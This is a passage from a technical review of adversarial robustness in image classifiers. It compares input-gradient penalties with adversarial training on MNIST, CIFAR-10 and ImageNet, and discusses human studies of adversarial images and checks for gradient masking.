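The paper gives p-values only for unreasonable mistakes. On MNIST, participants judged 58.2% of the penalized network's mistakes unreasonable, compared with 74.0% of the normal network's (p = 0.07). On SVHN, the figures were 18.5% and 36.7% (p = 0.08). Neither difference is significant at the usual 5% level.

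Counting "N/A" as reasonable also favours any network whose attacked images are unrecognizable. This has little effect on MNIST, where first choices account for 14.4 points of the 15.8-point difference in reasonable mistakes. On SVHN, 11.9 of the 18.2 points come from second choices and "N/A" answers, which the paper does not report separately.

Part of the MNIST result may be explained by how much each image was altered. JSMA stops once the network predicts the target, so it tends to change more pixels when the network is harder to fool. A heavily altered digit is more likely to look like something else, wherever the changes fall. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), which introduced JSMA, tested altered MNIST digits on 349 people and found that the great majority remained recognizable. This agrees with the 2.0% for the normal network.

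After the labelling, participants compared grids of MNIST images from the three networks. All the written comments described the penalized network's images as clearly different, and many of these images struck people as "actually fairly convincing". One participant said the changes felt "more intentional". Few participants noticed any difference between the normal and distilled networks' images.

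### What the ratings measured

Participants rated adversarial images, not saliency maps. If an attacker has to turn an image into a plausible 7 before the network classifies it as a 7, the features that push the network towards that classification resemble the ones people use. This is evidence about where following the gradients leads after many steps, but it does not show which pixels determined the network's classification of the original image, or whether someone who saw the saliency map could predict when the network would fail.

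Bhusal and colleagues later asked 65 people to rate saliency maps. Participants found the maps more sufficient and trustworthy as explanations when the network combined adversarial training with a layer that smooths its internal activations. These ratings measure how the maps look to people, not how accurately they reflect what the network computes.

Ross and Doshi-Velez judged the input gradients by eye and said they could make no quantitative claims about them. They displayed each network's certainty gradients, and those of the penalized networks looked smoother and made more intuitive sense. When they varied λ on SVHN, the gradients tended to look more readable at values that gave higher accuracy under FGSM.

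### The claim that adversarial training brings little interpretability

The gradients of the adversarially trained networks looked only slightly more readable than those of the normally trained ones. Ross and Doshi-Velez thought this strongly suggested that adversarial training works differently from the gradient penalty and is not associated with greater interpretability. They acknowledged that confirming this would take a larger human study that included adversarially trained networks, which their study had left out.

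Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) reached the opposite conclusion within months in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They trained networks with PGD on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a simplified version of ImageNet, and plotted the loss gradients without smoothing. The gradients followed edges and other recognizable features, while those of normally trained networks looked like noise. When they attacked the PGD-trained networks with budgets much larger than those used in training, the images came to resemble another class. Ross and Doshi-Velez had reported the same effect for their penalized networks.

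Differences in the strength of the training probably explain the disagreement. One-step adversarial training often produces little real robustness, and Srinivas and colleagues later found that the gradients of weakly robust networks do not align with human perception. But Tsipras and colleagues had also judged their images by eye and called the experiments exploratory. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) noted that claims that robust models align with human perception were still based mostly on visualizations.

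Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, added the missing test of adversarially trained networks with human subjects. They altered photographs to make a network report one of nine animal categories, then showed each result to people for a fifth of a second. The changes had the same Euclidean budget of 30 for every network, which is about 8% of the brightness range per value. Images made using networks adversarially trained at a budget of 3 or 10 led people to choose the target category about 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Changes made using a normally trained network did not lead people toward the target category.

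This is stronger evidence than the JSMA result because the budgets were equal, so a larger budget cannot explain the difference. Networks trained at a budget of 1 were less aligned with people than those trained at 3, while training at 10 made the attacks less efficient at disrupting people's answers.

People and a network can classify images differently even when the same attack works on both. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures, each of which made two of four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers confidently disagree. They then asked 60 people to choose between the two classifiers' answers. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time on the images made with it. The average had to be 50%, because every choice agreed with exactly one of the two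 classifiers. The results for 17 other robust models, which played no part in creating the images, are more informative. These models agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

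## Comparison with adversarial training on ImageNet

Researchers usually scale ImageNet photographs to 224 by 224 pixels, and adversarial training on images of that size takes a lot of computation. A gradient penalty that takes less computation would be most useful there if it protected the network about as well. Early results were discouraging, but in 2024 a network trained with a gradient penalty came within five percentage points of an adversarially trained one.

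### The 2019 networks

Finlay and Oberman trained two 50-layer residual networks (ResNet-50) with the penalty, each in about 33 hours on four consumer GPUs, compared with 20 hours for normal training. Two other groups had needed more than a week and dozens or hundreds of GPUs for adversarial training on ImageNet, so Finlay and Oberman did not train an adversarial baseline.

They trained ReLU networks with a squared ℓ2 penalty on the loss gradient, approximated with finite differences. To measure robustness, they ran four attacks on 1,000 images and kept the smallest successful change to each image. They counted a prediction as correct if the true class was among the network's top five. By this lenient standard, the network trained with λ = 1 had 47.2% accuracy under max-norm attacks at ε = 2/255, compared with 9.8% for the normally trained network. The λ = 1 network's accuracy fell to 4.1%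 at ε = 8/255. Its clean accuracy was 89.7%, compared with 93.1% for the normally trained network.

An ℓ2 penalty is better suited to Euclidean attacks, and the network was more robust against them. The average size of the smallest successful perturbation rose from 0.55 to 1.75.

Finlay and Oberman concluded that the penalty was competitive with adversarial training, but their direct comparison was on CIFAR-10. At a perturbation size of 8/255, their best penalized network had 41.3% accuracy, compared with 54.0% for a network trained with seven-step PGD. The penalized network had higher clean accuracy (91.0% against 83.7%) and took less than half as long to train.

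### A penalized vision transformer

In 2024, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues made the missing comparison between input-gradient regularization and adversarial training on ImageNet. They used Swin-B, the base-size Swin Transformer, which has about 88 million parameters. This vision transformer divides an image into small patches and combines information from patches in the same window, shifting the windows between layers.

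Both copies of the model started from a publicly available network that had already been trained normally. This cut the remaining training from 300 passes through the data to 100, or from about three weeks to one on eight V100 GPUs. One copy was trained on unattacked images with the ℓ1 penalty on the loss gradient, and the other on images attacked with PGD-3 under a max-norm budget of 4/255. Both followed an adversarial training recipe that Chang Liu, Dong and colleagues published in 2023, except that the penalized copy used a slightly larger batch, half the peak learning rate and a higher learning rate at the start of the warm-up.

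| Training of Swin-B | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.749 |
| ℓ1 gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.848 |
| PGD-3 adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.943 |

At 4/255, the penalized network had 92% of the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy, and each training batch took 63% as long. The adversarial baseline was strong, with robust accuracy close to the 56.16% of the public Swin-B from the 2023 recipe, which trained for the full 300 passes.

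The penalty saved computation but hardly any clean accuracy. It lowered clean accuracy by 6.4 points, and adversarial training lowered it by 7.0.

The gap in robust accuracy grew with the budget, from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255. Adversarial training might have done better at the two smaller budgets if the model had also been trained with a smaller budget. At larger budgets, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used 100-step PGD instead of AutoAttack to save time. The gap stayed below ten points up to 32/255.

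The batch times agree with a count of passes through the network. A normal update takes one forward and one backward pass. Each PGD step adds two more, so PGD-3 takes eight. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count five passes for an update with the penalty, which predicts that it takes 2.5 times as long as a normal update. The measured ratio was 2.47. Etmann's operation count implies only about four passes. Finlay and Oberman's finite-difference method took about 1.6 to 1.7 times as long as normal training, though on a different network and different hardware.

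Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues then fine-tuned the penalized network for 30 more passes at several values of λ. At λ = 1.4, the most robust setting, it reached 52.48% robust accuracy, 3.6 points below adversarial training. Its clean accuracy, about 76.2%, was also lower than the adversarially trained network's.

They also applied the penalty to altered images. Adding Gaussian noise to the images raised robust accuracy by about 0.4 points. Fine-tuning the adversarially trained network for one pass with the penalty on PGD-3 images raised its robust accuracy from 56.12% to 56.49% but lowered its clean accuracy by 0.6 points.

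### Where the penalized network falls behind

On unaltered images, the two robust networks have almost the same loss gradient size and curvature. The average Euclidean length of the loss gradient was 0.31 for both, compared with 28.7 for the normally trained network. The loss's curvature in its most curved direction averaged 0.79 for the penalized network and 0.75 for the adversarially trained one, compared with around a million for the normally trained network.

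Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the loss at points between each image and its attacked version. Very close to the image, the gradient-regularized network had a lower loss than the adversarially trained one. Further out, its gradient and curvature grew faster, and its loss became the higher of the two.

Another test measured how far the loss departed from a straight line between two random points within the budget. The average squared error was more than twice as large for the penalized network as for the adversarially trained one, although both were far more linear than the normal network.

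One would expect this of a penalty that acts only at the training image, and it would explain why the gap widens as the budget grows. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the penalized network may have overfitted to the unaltered images.

The networks also differed on images they misclassified before any attack. On these images, the adversarially trained network nearly always had large loss gradients, while the penalized network often had small ones. Small gradients at a misclassified image do not improve robust accuracy, because the image already counts as an error, so some of the penalty's effect may be wasted.

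The adversarially trained network also had more gradient entries very close to zero than the gradient-regularized network, almost all of them in the green channel. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried to reproduce this by doubling the penalty on the green channel, but clean and robust accuracy both fell by about 0.3 points.

### The activation function

To find out why earlier penalties had done so much worse, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues turned to ResNet-50, which takes less compute to train. They replaced the ReLUs in a normally trained network with GELU or SiLU, two smooth alternatives. This reduced clean accuracy to 0%, so they retrained the network normally for three passes over the training data and gave the ReLU version the same extra training. They then trained copies of each network for 50 passes with either the penalty or PGD-3. They kept the normalization layers fixed throughout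 so that these could not affect the comparison.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Activation | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% |
| Gradient penalty | GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% |
| Gradient penalty | SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% |
| PGD-3 | ReLU | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| PGD-3 | GELU | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| PGD-3 | SiLU | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Switching from ReLU to GELU raised robust accuracy by 23 points under the penalty and by one point under adversarial training. With either smooth activation, the penalty reached about 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training, the same proportion as on Swin-B. Both methods gave much lower robust accuracy on ResNet-50 than on Swin-B, so the penalty did not cause the drop.

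The experiment is good evidence that ReLU prevents the penalty from working at the strength it needs to rival adversarial training. It provides less evidence about weaker penalties, because the ReLU network was tested at only one strength, and its 16.94% clean accuracy means that training had failed outright. In contrast, Finlay and Oberman's ReLU networks kept most of their clean accuracy but were not very robust, perhaps because the penalty was too weak or because its norm did not match the attack.

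Other failures may have occurred because gradient regularization needs an adaptive optimizer and a gentle warm-up. Some early failures may have been unrelated to training. For example, Yu and colleagues' penalized MNIST network failed only at perturbation budgets so large that the gradient at the image may be a poor guide to the loss at the edge of the allowed range.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* also reports that ResNet-50 is highly sensitive to its activation function. Its experiments used Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, and measured whether an attack could change the network's explanations. Replacing the activation function after training made the explanations much more robust but could greatly reduce accuracy. The paper's implicit curvature regularization made the explanations about as robust as an explicit curvature penalty did,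 with about a quarter of the training compute.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer residual network. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the penalized network kept 39.60% accuracy and the adversarially trained one 42.05%. The penalized network's clean accuracy was eight points higher, at 77.74%. These networks may not have been trained as well as they could be. The normally trained one reached only 89.4% clean accuracy, while a standard ResNet-18 reaches 93.0% in Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026).

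### Checks for gradient masking

A method that works by shrinking gradients invites the suspicion that it merely hides them from the attacker. AutoAttack offers some protection against this, since one of its four attacks uses no gradients. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran several further checks on the penalized Swin-B at 4/255:

- Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02 percentage points.
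- Adding two more attacks, one with a different loss, raised it by 0.08 points.
- PGD images made on the adversarially trained network were less effective than images made on the penalized network itself. Accuracy was 63.6% against the former and about 54% against the latter.
- PGD that followed the gradient itself instead of its signs left 65% accuracy, so the usual max-norm attack was the stronger one.
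- Accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the budget grew.

If the networks were masking their gradients, one would expect transferred images to fool them more often than direct attacks, or attacks with very large budgets to fail. Neither happened. Finlay and Oberman had also checked for masking with two other attacks, one that needs no gradients and one that searches further from the original image. PGD found the closest adversarial image in most cases, but one of the other attacks found a closer one for a significant share of images, so using PGD alone would have made the networks look more robust than they were.

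None of these checks used an attack designed specifically for penalized networks. Attacks tailored to a defence can lower accuracy below what AutoAttack measures. For example, RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, reports that a CIFAR-10 network with an added operation called MeanSparse kept 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack but 73.10% under PGD attacks that replaced the operation with a smoother approximation when computing gradients. A penalized Swin-B has no such added operation, so an adaptive attacker has a less obvious target.

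### One threat model and one recipe

All the ImageNet results for the penalized Swin-B are for max-norm attacks, and robustness to one kind of attack carries over only partly to others. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that the adversarially trained Swin-B from the 2023 recipe kept 56.2% accuracy under a max-norm attack of size 4/255, 47.9% under a Euclidean attack of size 2, and 23.9% under an ℓ1 attack (which limits the total change across all values) of size 75.

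The last two budgets allow only a small total change. For comparison, changing every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by 4/255 gives a Euclidean distance of about 6 and an ℓ1 distance of about 2,400. But these two budgets allow large changes to a few values, which the max-norm budget forbids. For example, an attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 75 could change 75 values from 0 to 1.

The penalty could have a similar weakness. To first order, the effect of an ℓ1 attack depends only on the gradient's largest entry in magnitude, whereas the penalty limits the sum of all the magnitudes. A gradient with one fairly large entry and many tiny ones has a small sum, so the penalty is small even though the model may still be vulnerable to an ℓ1 attack. Testing the penalized Swin-B under Euclidean and ℓ1 attacks would show whether this happens in practice.

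The training recipe can matter more than the choice between the two methods. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) trained Swin-B with PGD-5 for ten epochs on ImageNet. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 was 37.91%, or 38.61% with the paper's improvements, then a record. The 2023 recipe, which used fewer PGD steps but trained for much longer, added more than 17 points. The penalized network exceeds the 2022 record by 13 points, largely because it used the later recipe.

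That recipe was designed for adversarial training, and one tuned for the penalty might do even better. The penalty might also depend on part of the existing recipe, such as starting from a normally trained model or heavily augmenting the images. No independent group appears to have repeated the ImageNet experiment, so these questions remain open.

### Cheaper adversarial training

Adversarial training can also use fewer steps than PGD-3. Training with k gradient steps takes 2(k + 1) passes per batch, so one-step training takes four, compared with the five that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count for the penalty. If one-step training were reliable, the penalty would lose its advantage in computation.

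One-step training is prone to catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness to PGD during training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues saw this when they trained Swin-B on FGSM images with a random starting point. The network collapsed after the 43rd pass through the data, and at the 57th it had 52% accuracy under FGSM but only 9.8% under 100-step PGD. Just before the collapse, it was 0.8 points less robust than the penalized network, which trained for 100 passes without collapsing.

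*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) describes two well-known variants of fast adversarial training intended to make it more reliable. Free-AT uses the same backward pass to update the perturbation and the network, and N-FGSM adds stronger noise before the step and omits a clipping operation. Vision transformers may be less prone to the problem, though the Swin-B collapse shows that they are not immune. *SORA* (2026) found little sign of the problem when training small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of medical images, but it did not test ImageNet.

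Wang and colleagues found a method that did work on ImageNet and needed less computation. They trained a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) mostly on images shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels, using one PGD step, and finished with a short period of PGD-3 at full size. Compared with using full-size images throughout, this lowered clean accuracy from 75.5% to 73.0% and accuracy under 20-step PGD from 54.5% to 52.5%. Shrinking the images cut computation by three quarters in the first stage and by about 65% overall, since the final stage still used full-size images.

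Using three steps in the first stage doubled that stage's compute and did not improve robust accuracy. With one step in both stages, the network had 75.0% clean accuracy and 50.6% accuracy under 20-step PGD, so one-step training did not collapse here.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the penalized Swin-B's 51.58%, because the networks, training schedules and attacks all differ. In each paper's own comparison, the penalty saved 37% of the time per batch and lost 4.5 points of robust accuracy relative to PGD-3, while shrinking the images saved about 65% of the computation and lost 2 points relative to full-size training. Adversarial training on smaller images is therefore the better-supported way to save computation on ImageNet. Combining the penalty with smaller images is presumably possible, and might save more than either change alone.

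### Robust accuracy since 2024

Wang and colleagues used the computation they saved to train much larger networks. Their largest had about a billion parameters and was trained on DataComp-1B, which contains over a billion captioned images from the web. It reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255, using about 12 times as much computation as the previous best network. Its clean accuracy nearly matched that of the normally trained Swin-B. It was also far more robust than earlier networks to attacks it wasn't trained on, with 70.4% accuracy under the Euclidean attack and 46.7% under the ℓ1 attack.

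| Year of result | Network | Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Swin-B | PGD-5, ten passes, with improvements | 74.4% | 38.6% |
| 2023 | Swin-B | PGD-3, 300 passes | 76.2% | 56.2% |
| 2024 | Swin-B | ℓ1 gradient penalty | 77.8% | 51.6% |
| 2024 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | Adversarial training | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| 2024 | ViT-g/14 | Adversarial training on over a billion images | 83.9% | 71.0% |

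The MeanSparse result comes from Bunzel's July 2026 survey of RobustBench, where MeanSparse ranked first on ImageNet. An adapted attack might lower its score, as happened on CIFAR-10. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) ranks a Swin-L by Xu and colleagues first. Both rankings are incomplete, since Wang and colleagues' network scored well above MeanSparse. The newest model Bunzel found on the leaderboard was from 2024.

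Small differences between published figures may also come from the choice of test images. In November 2026, Reznik and colleagues still used the 2023 recipe's Swin-L as one of their leading robust classifiers. They reported 62.3% accuracy under AutoAttack on 1,000 images, while Wang and colleagues list 59.6% for the same network on RobustBench's 5,000 images. With 1,000 images, chance alone typically shifts such a result by about 1.5 points.

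Adversarial training still reduces clean accuracy in most cases. Bunzel compared 30 robust ImageNet models with normally trained networks of the same design and found an average loss of 8.5 points. The largest loss was 20.5 points, and one model gained 0.4. The penalized Swin-B's loss of 6.4 points is 2.1 points smaller than that average. Without adversarial training, models usually have almost no robustness. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that AutoAttack reduced nearly all such models to below 10% accuracy.

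Researchers have since extended adversarial training to models that combine images and text. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) used it both to train CLIP, which matches images to captions, and to teach a chatbot-style model to follow instructions about images. Adversarial training can greatly reduce clean accuracy in these models too. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) tested such models across 16 datasets, on categories they had not been specifically trained to recognize. Existing robust versions had 49% to 56% clean accuracy, while the paper's own method, which focuses on making the early layers robust, kept 64% to 67%. One variant needed no training and was about as robust on average as an adversarially fine-tuned model, at 48.4% against 48.2%.

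## Experiments that train for meaningful gradients and then test robustness

Robust networks tend to have more meaningful gradients than ordinary ones, but this does not show that meaningful gradients make a network robust. Some other change, such as shorter gradients, could cause both the robustness and the meaningful gradients. Several groups therefore trained networks to have gradients with a chosen direction or appearance, then attacked the networks to test whether they had become more robust.

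### Direction and length

Most of these experiments use cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, whatever their lengths. Training with a loss of 1 minus the cosine turns the gradient towards a target without restricting its length. This matters because shortening the gradient can by itself make a network more robust.

However, changing a gradient's direction can also change its length. In the earlier two-pixel example, the weights (4, −3) and (2, 1) both give the image (2, 1) a score of 5. If the target direction is (2, 1), changing the weights from the first pair to the second raises the cosine from 0.45 to 1, but it also shortens the gradient from 5 to 2.24. Leaving length out of the loss therefore doesn't rule it out as the cause. The experimenter also needs to measure the length, or compare the result with a network trained only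 to have short gradients.

### Saliency maps from a robust network

Noack, Ahern and colleagues controlled direction and length with separate terms in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*. Their method, Interpretation Regularization, minimizes

L − λ_d · cos(∇ₓs_c, I) + λ_m‖∇ₓs_c‖₂

where s_c is the correct class's score and I is a target saliency map. The best targets came from a network adversarially trained against Euclidean attacks. Some were that network's plain gradients. Others used SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients at 50 noisy copies of the image, and then set every value close to the map's mean to zero.

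For comparison, the researchers also used maps from a normally trained network and pixel-scrambled versions of the robust network's SmoothGrad maps. Scrambling keeps a map's values but removes its spatial structure, so training with a scrambled map combines the length penalty with a meaningless direction. Another comparison network was trained with a penalty on the full Jacobian and no target. The table gives accuracy under 40-step PGD with a max-norm budget.

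| Training | MNIST, ε = 0.2 | CIFAR-10, ε = 4/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Jacobian penalty | 60.6% | 32.3% | 2.5% |
| Scrambled SmoothGrad maps | 54.4% | 29.2% | 1.9% |
| Normal network's SmoothGrad maps | 56.0% | 28.0% | 1.8% |
| Robust network's plain gradients | 64.0% | 39.9% | 8.2% |
| Robust network's SmoothGrad maps | 66.9% | 46.6% | 14.3% |
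| Adversarial training | 73.0% | 59.4% | 25.4% |

On MNIST, most of the improvement did not require a meaningful target. The scrambled maps raised accuracy by 45 points, and the intact maps added 13 more. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the scrambled maps barely raised accuracy, so nearly all of the improvement depended on the intact maps.

Gradient length does not explain the difference in robustness between the targets. The Jacobian penalty produced shorter gradients than Interpretation Regularization but less robustness. In another MNIST experiment, the researchers scrambled between 10% and 100% of the pixels in each map. Scrambling more pixels lowered robust accuracy, even though the gradients became shorter. Comparing gradient lengths across networks can mislead, because dividing every class score by a constant greater than 1 shortens the gradients without changing any decision. The researchers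 limited this problem by giving the networks roughly equal loss on clean validation images.

The evaluation has two weaknesses. It used only PGD, and it averaged accuracy over three random restarts, whereas a real attacker would keep the most damaging result for each image. The researchers also tuned λ_d and λ_m for the robust network's plain gradients and reused those values for every other target, which may have disadvantaged the normal network's maps.

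### Whether the robust network passes on its robustness

Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. If the teacher is robust, its gradients may transfer that robustness to the student, whether or not people find the gradients meaningful.

A student network can gain robustness by learning to match a robust teacher's input gradients. *What it Thinks is Important is Important* (2019) trained students to produce gradients that a discriminator network could not distinguish from the teacher's. This transferred robustness between different tasks and network designs. *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (2021) instead penalizes the Euclidean distance between the student's and teacher's loss gradients, so the student learns to match their length as well as their direction. The paper proves that, under two assumptions, the student's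 certified robustness is at least equal to the teacher's. *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* (2023) also aims to match the teacher's gradients, but without computing the gradients directly.

Noack and colleagues argue that their method does more than distil the teacher's robustness. SmoothGrad maps usually worked better as training targets than plain gradients from the same teacher. On MNIST at ε = 0.25, the student trained on them reached 41.2% accuracy, compared with the teacher's 32.1%. But SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of an input, so its maps reflect how the teacher behaves throughout a neighbourhood of that input. They may therefore convey more of the teacher's robustness as well as being easier to read.

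The normal network's maps are a better test, because that network had little robustness to pass on. Smoothing them raised the student's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 from 16.7% to 28.0%. This suggests that smoother targets help, but scrambled maps still gave slightly higher accuracy. The experiments therefore do not show that training on readable maps makes a network robust without a robust teacher.

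Targets can also come from annotations. *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) used bounding boxes and object outlines as rough saliency maps during training. It reported better robustness on four image datasets, and that more detailed maps gave more robust networks.

### Targets that point towards other classes

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, avoided robust teachers because using them would make the argument circular. They minimized

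L + λ Σₖ [1 − cos(∇ₓsₖ, tₖ)]

where tₖ is a target for class k. The network saw only ordinary training images, and the extra term ignored the gradient's length. They tried four sources of targets. The first three point from the current image x towards a representative of class k, so tₖ = rₖ − x:

- One image: rₖ is an arbitrary training image of the class.
- Class mean: rₖ is the average of the class's training images.
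- Nearest neighbour: rₖ is the image closest to x in a limited sample from the class.
- Score-based gradients: tₖ comes from a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step.

The diffusion model estimates the direction in which an image becomes more typical of class k, and the direction in which it becomes more typical of images in general. Subtracting the second from the first gives the direction that makes class k more probable, which is an estimate of the Bayes-optimal classifier's gradient. The model makes these estimates for noisy images, so the researchers had to choose a noise level. Too little noise makes the two directions nearly identical and their difference meaningless, while too much gives a result that has little to do with the image.

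A two-dimensional example shows why such targets could help. Ganz and colleagues placed all the data on the line x₂ = 2x₁, in clusters that alternated between two classes. A normally trained network classified every test point correctly but had 0% accuracy under a PGD attack too small to move a point from one class to the other. Its decision boundary ran close to the line. Training with nearest-neighbour targets, which lie along that line, moved the boundary away from it and raised accuracy under attack to 75.5%.

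The main experiments used AutoAttack. These are the results for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Euclidean, ε = 0.5 | Max norm, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One image | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Class mean | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Nearest neighbour | 80.7% | 42.1% | 7.5% |
| Score-based gradients | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
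| Adversarial training, Euclidean | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial training, max norm | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

The score-based network was almost as robust to Euclidean attacks as an adversarially trained network, but much less robust to max-norm attacks than the network trained against them. It also lost 15 points of clean accuracy. Across different values of λ, networks with stronger alignment were more robust. They also gave more recognizable changes when the researchers altered images to raise a class's probability.

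Results on other datasets varied. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, score-based gradients gave 43.5% accuracy at a max-norm budget of 4/255, compared with 28.3% for adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, they gave 8.2% at 8/255, compared with 14.6% for adversarial training. On Tiny ImageNet, max-norm accuracy rose only from 0% to 5.5%.

Adding the alignment term to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean and robust accuracy, also raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under max-norm attacks from 43.5% to 45.8% and clean accuracy from 83.0% to 84.6%.

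These experiments are stronger evidence that the direction of the gradient matters than the Interpretation Regularization experiments are, because they tested robustness with AutoAttack and did not use a robust teacher. But the researchers did not report whether the gradients became shorter relative to the margins between class scores, as they do in the two-pixel example.

A target's quality may also depend on how much of it describes differences between classes. The targets rₖ − x all share the term −x. A network can produce this term by adding −‖x‖²/2 to every class score, which changes none of its predictions. Score-based targets have no such shared term, because their class-probability-weighted average is zero. This may be one reason they worked better.

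### Image edges on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used a much simpler target on ImageNet. They computed an edge map for each photograph by measuring how quickly brightness changes horizontally and vertically, squaring both values and adding them. They then used a cosine loss to align the gradient of one class's score with this map. At each step, they picked the class at random, favouring classes to which the network assigned high probability.

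They had first compared edges with the saliency maps of existing networks. For each of 10,000 validation images, they correlated the logarithm of the saliency map with the logarithm of the edge map, then averaged the correlations. They did the same for the absolute values of the loss gradient.

| Training of Swin-B | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, ε = 4/255 | Saliency–edge correlation | Loss gradient–edge correlation |
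|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84.19% | 0% | −0.45 | −0.44 |
| ℓ1 gradient penalty | 77.78% | 51.58% | +0.56 | +0.57 |
| PGD-3 adversarial training | 77.20% | 56.12% | +0.56 | +0.57 |
| Edge regularization | 76.80% | 35.02% | +0.61 | +0.39 |

The normally trained network was most sensitive in flat parts of the image, while both robust networks were most sensitive at edges. Training the network to be most sensitive at edges raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 0% to 35.02%, about 62% of the accuracy that adversarial training achieved. Yet the edge-regularized network had the highest saliency–edge correlation and was the least robust of the three regularized networks, so the correlation is a poor measure of robustness.

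One possible explanation, suggested by the last column, is that some of the edge-regularized network's alignment with edges had no effect on its decisions. The edge map is the same for every class, so the network can satisfy part of the objective with a term that all the class scores share, and that term cancels from the loss gradient. The two correlations are almost equal in the other three networks, but in this one the correlation drops from 0.61 to 0.39.

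Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues describe the result as independent of gradient length because the loss does not restrict length. But they give gradient lengths only for the other three networks, so whether length fell in this one is untested. It probably did, because an image that withstands the attack is still correctly classified, and a correctly classified ImageNet image has a loss of at most log 1,000, or 6.9. If the loss were linear within the budget, the gradient's ℓ1 norm on such an image could be at most 6.9 ÷ (4/255), or about 440, compared with an average of about 3,900 for a normally trained Swin-B.

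Two other versions of edge regularization failed. Aligning the loss gradient with edges made no progress in 27 passes through the data. Aligning the saliency map, which discards the gradient's signs, made the map resemble the edges, but the network was not robust. Its gradient often switched sign from one pixel to the next.

The two-pixel example shows how this can happen. The vulnerable weights (4, −3) have a cosine of only 0.45 with (2, 1), but their absolute values, (4, 3), have a cosine of 0.98, so a saliency map that plots absolute values would make the vulnerable model look almost perfectly aligned.

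### The image itself as the target

In *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier so that a discriminator could not distinguish its loss gradients from real images. An extra layer first converted the gradients to image-like values, so the method did not control their length. On MNIST, the network had 98.1% accuracy under 40-step PGD at ε = 0.3, compared with 0% for a normal network.

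That is higher than the 89.3% accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network under their strongest attack. However, Chan and colleagues tested their MNIST network only with FGSM and PGD. Both attacks follow the loss gradient, which the method reshapes, so the result could reflect gradient masking.

The same concern applies to *DeepDefense* (Lin, Yeap and colleagues, 2026), first released in November 2025. Lin, Yeap and colleagues align the loss gradient with the image, and the gradient at later layers with the input to each layer. They reason that if the gradient is a multiple of the image, changes at right angles to the image have no first-order effect on the loss. But a max-norm attacker can also make changes with a component along the image. If the gradient is c·x, these can raise the loss by about ε|c|‖x‖₁, so alignment alone does not limit the damage.

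They tested a small network with two convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, using only images that all the compared networks classified correctly. The results table does not list the perturbation budgets.

| Attack | DeepDefense | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 77.9% | 53.2% |
| PGD | 74.6% | 24.6% |
| APGD (automatic step size) | 57.8% | 42.5% |
| APGD-T (targeted version) | 19.4% | 28.0% |
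| Square Attack (black-box) | 57.3% | 27.9% |
| FAB | 98.5% | 97.1% |

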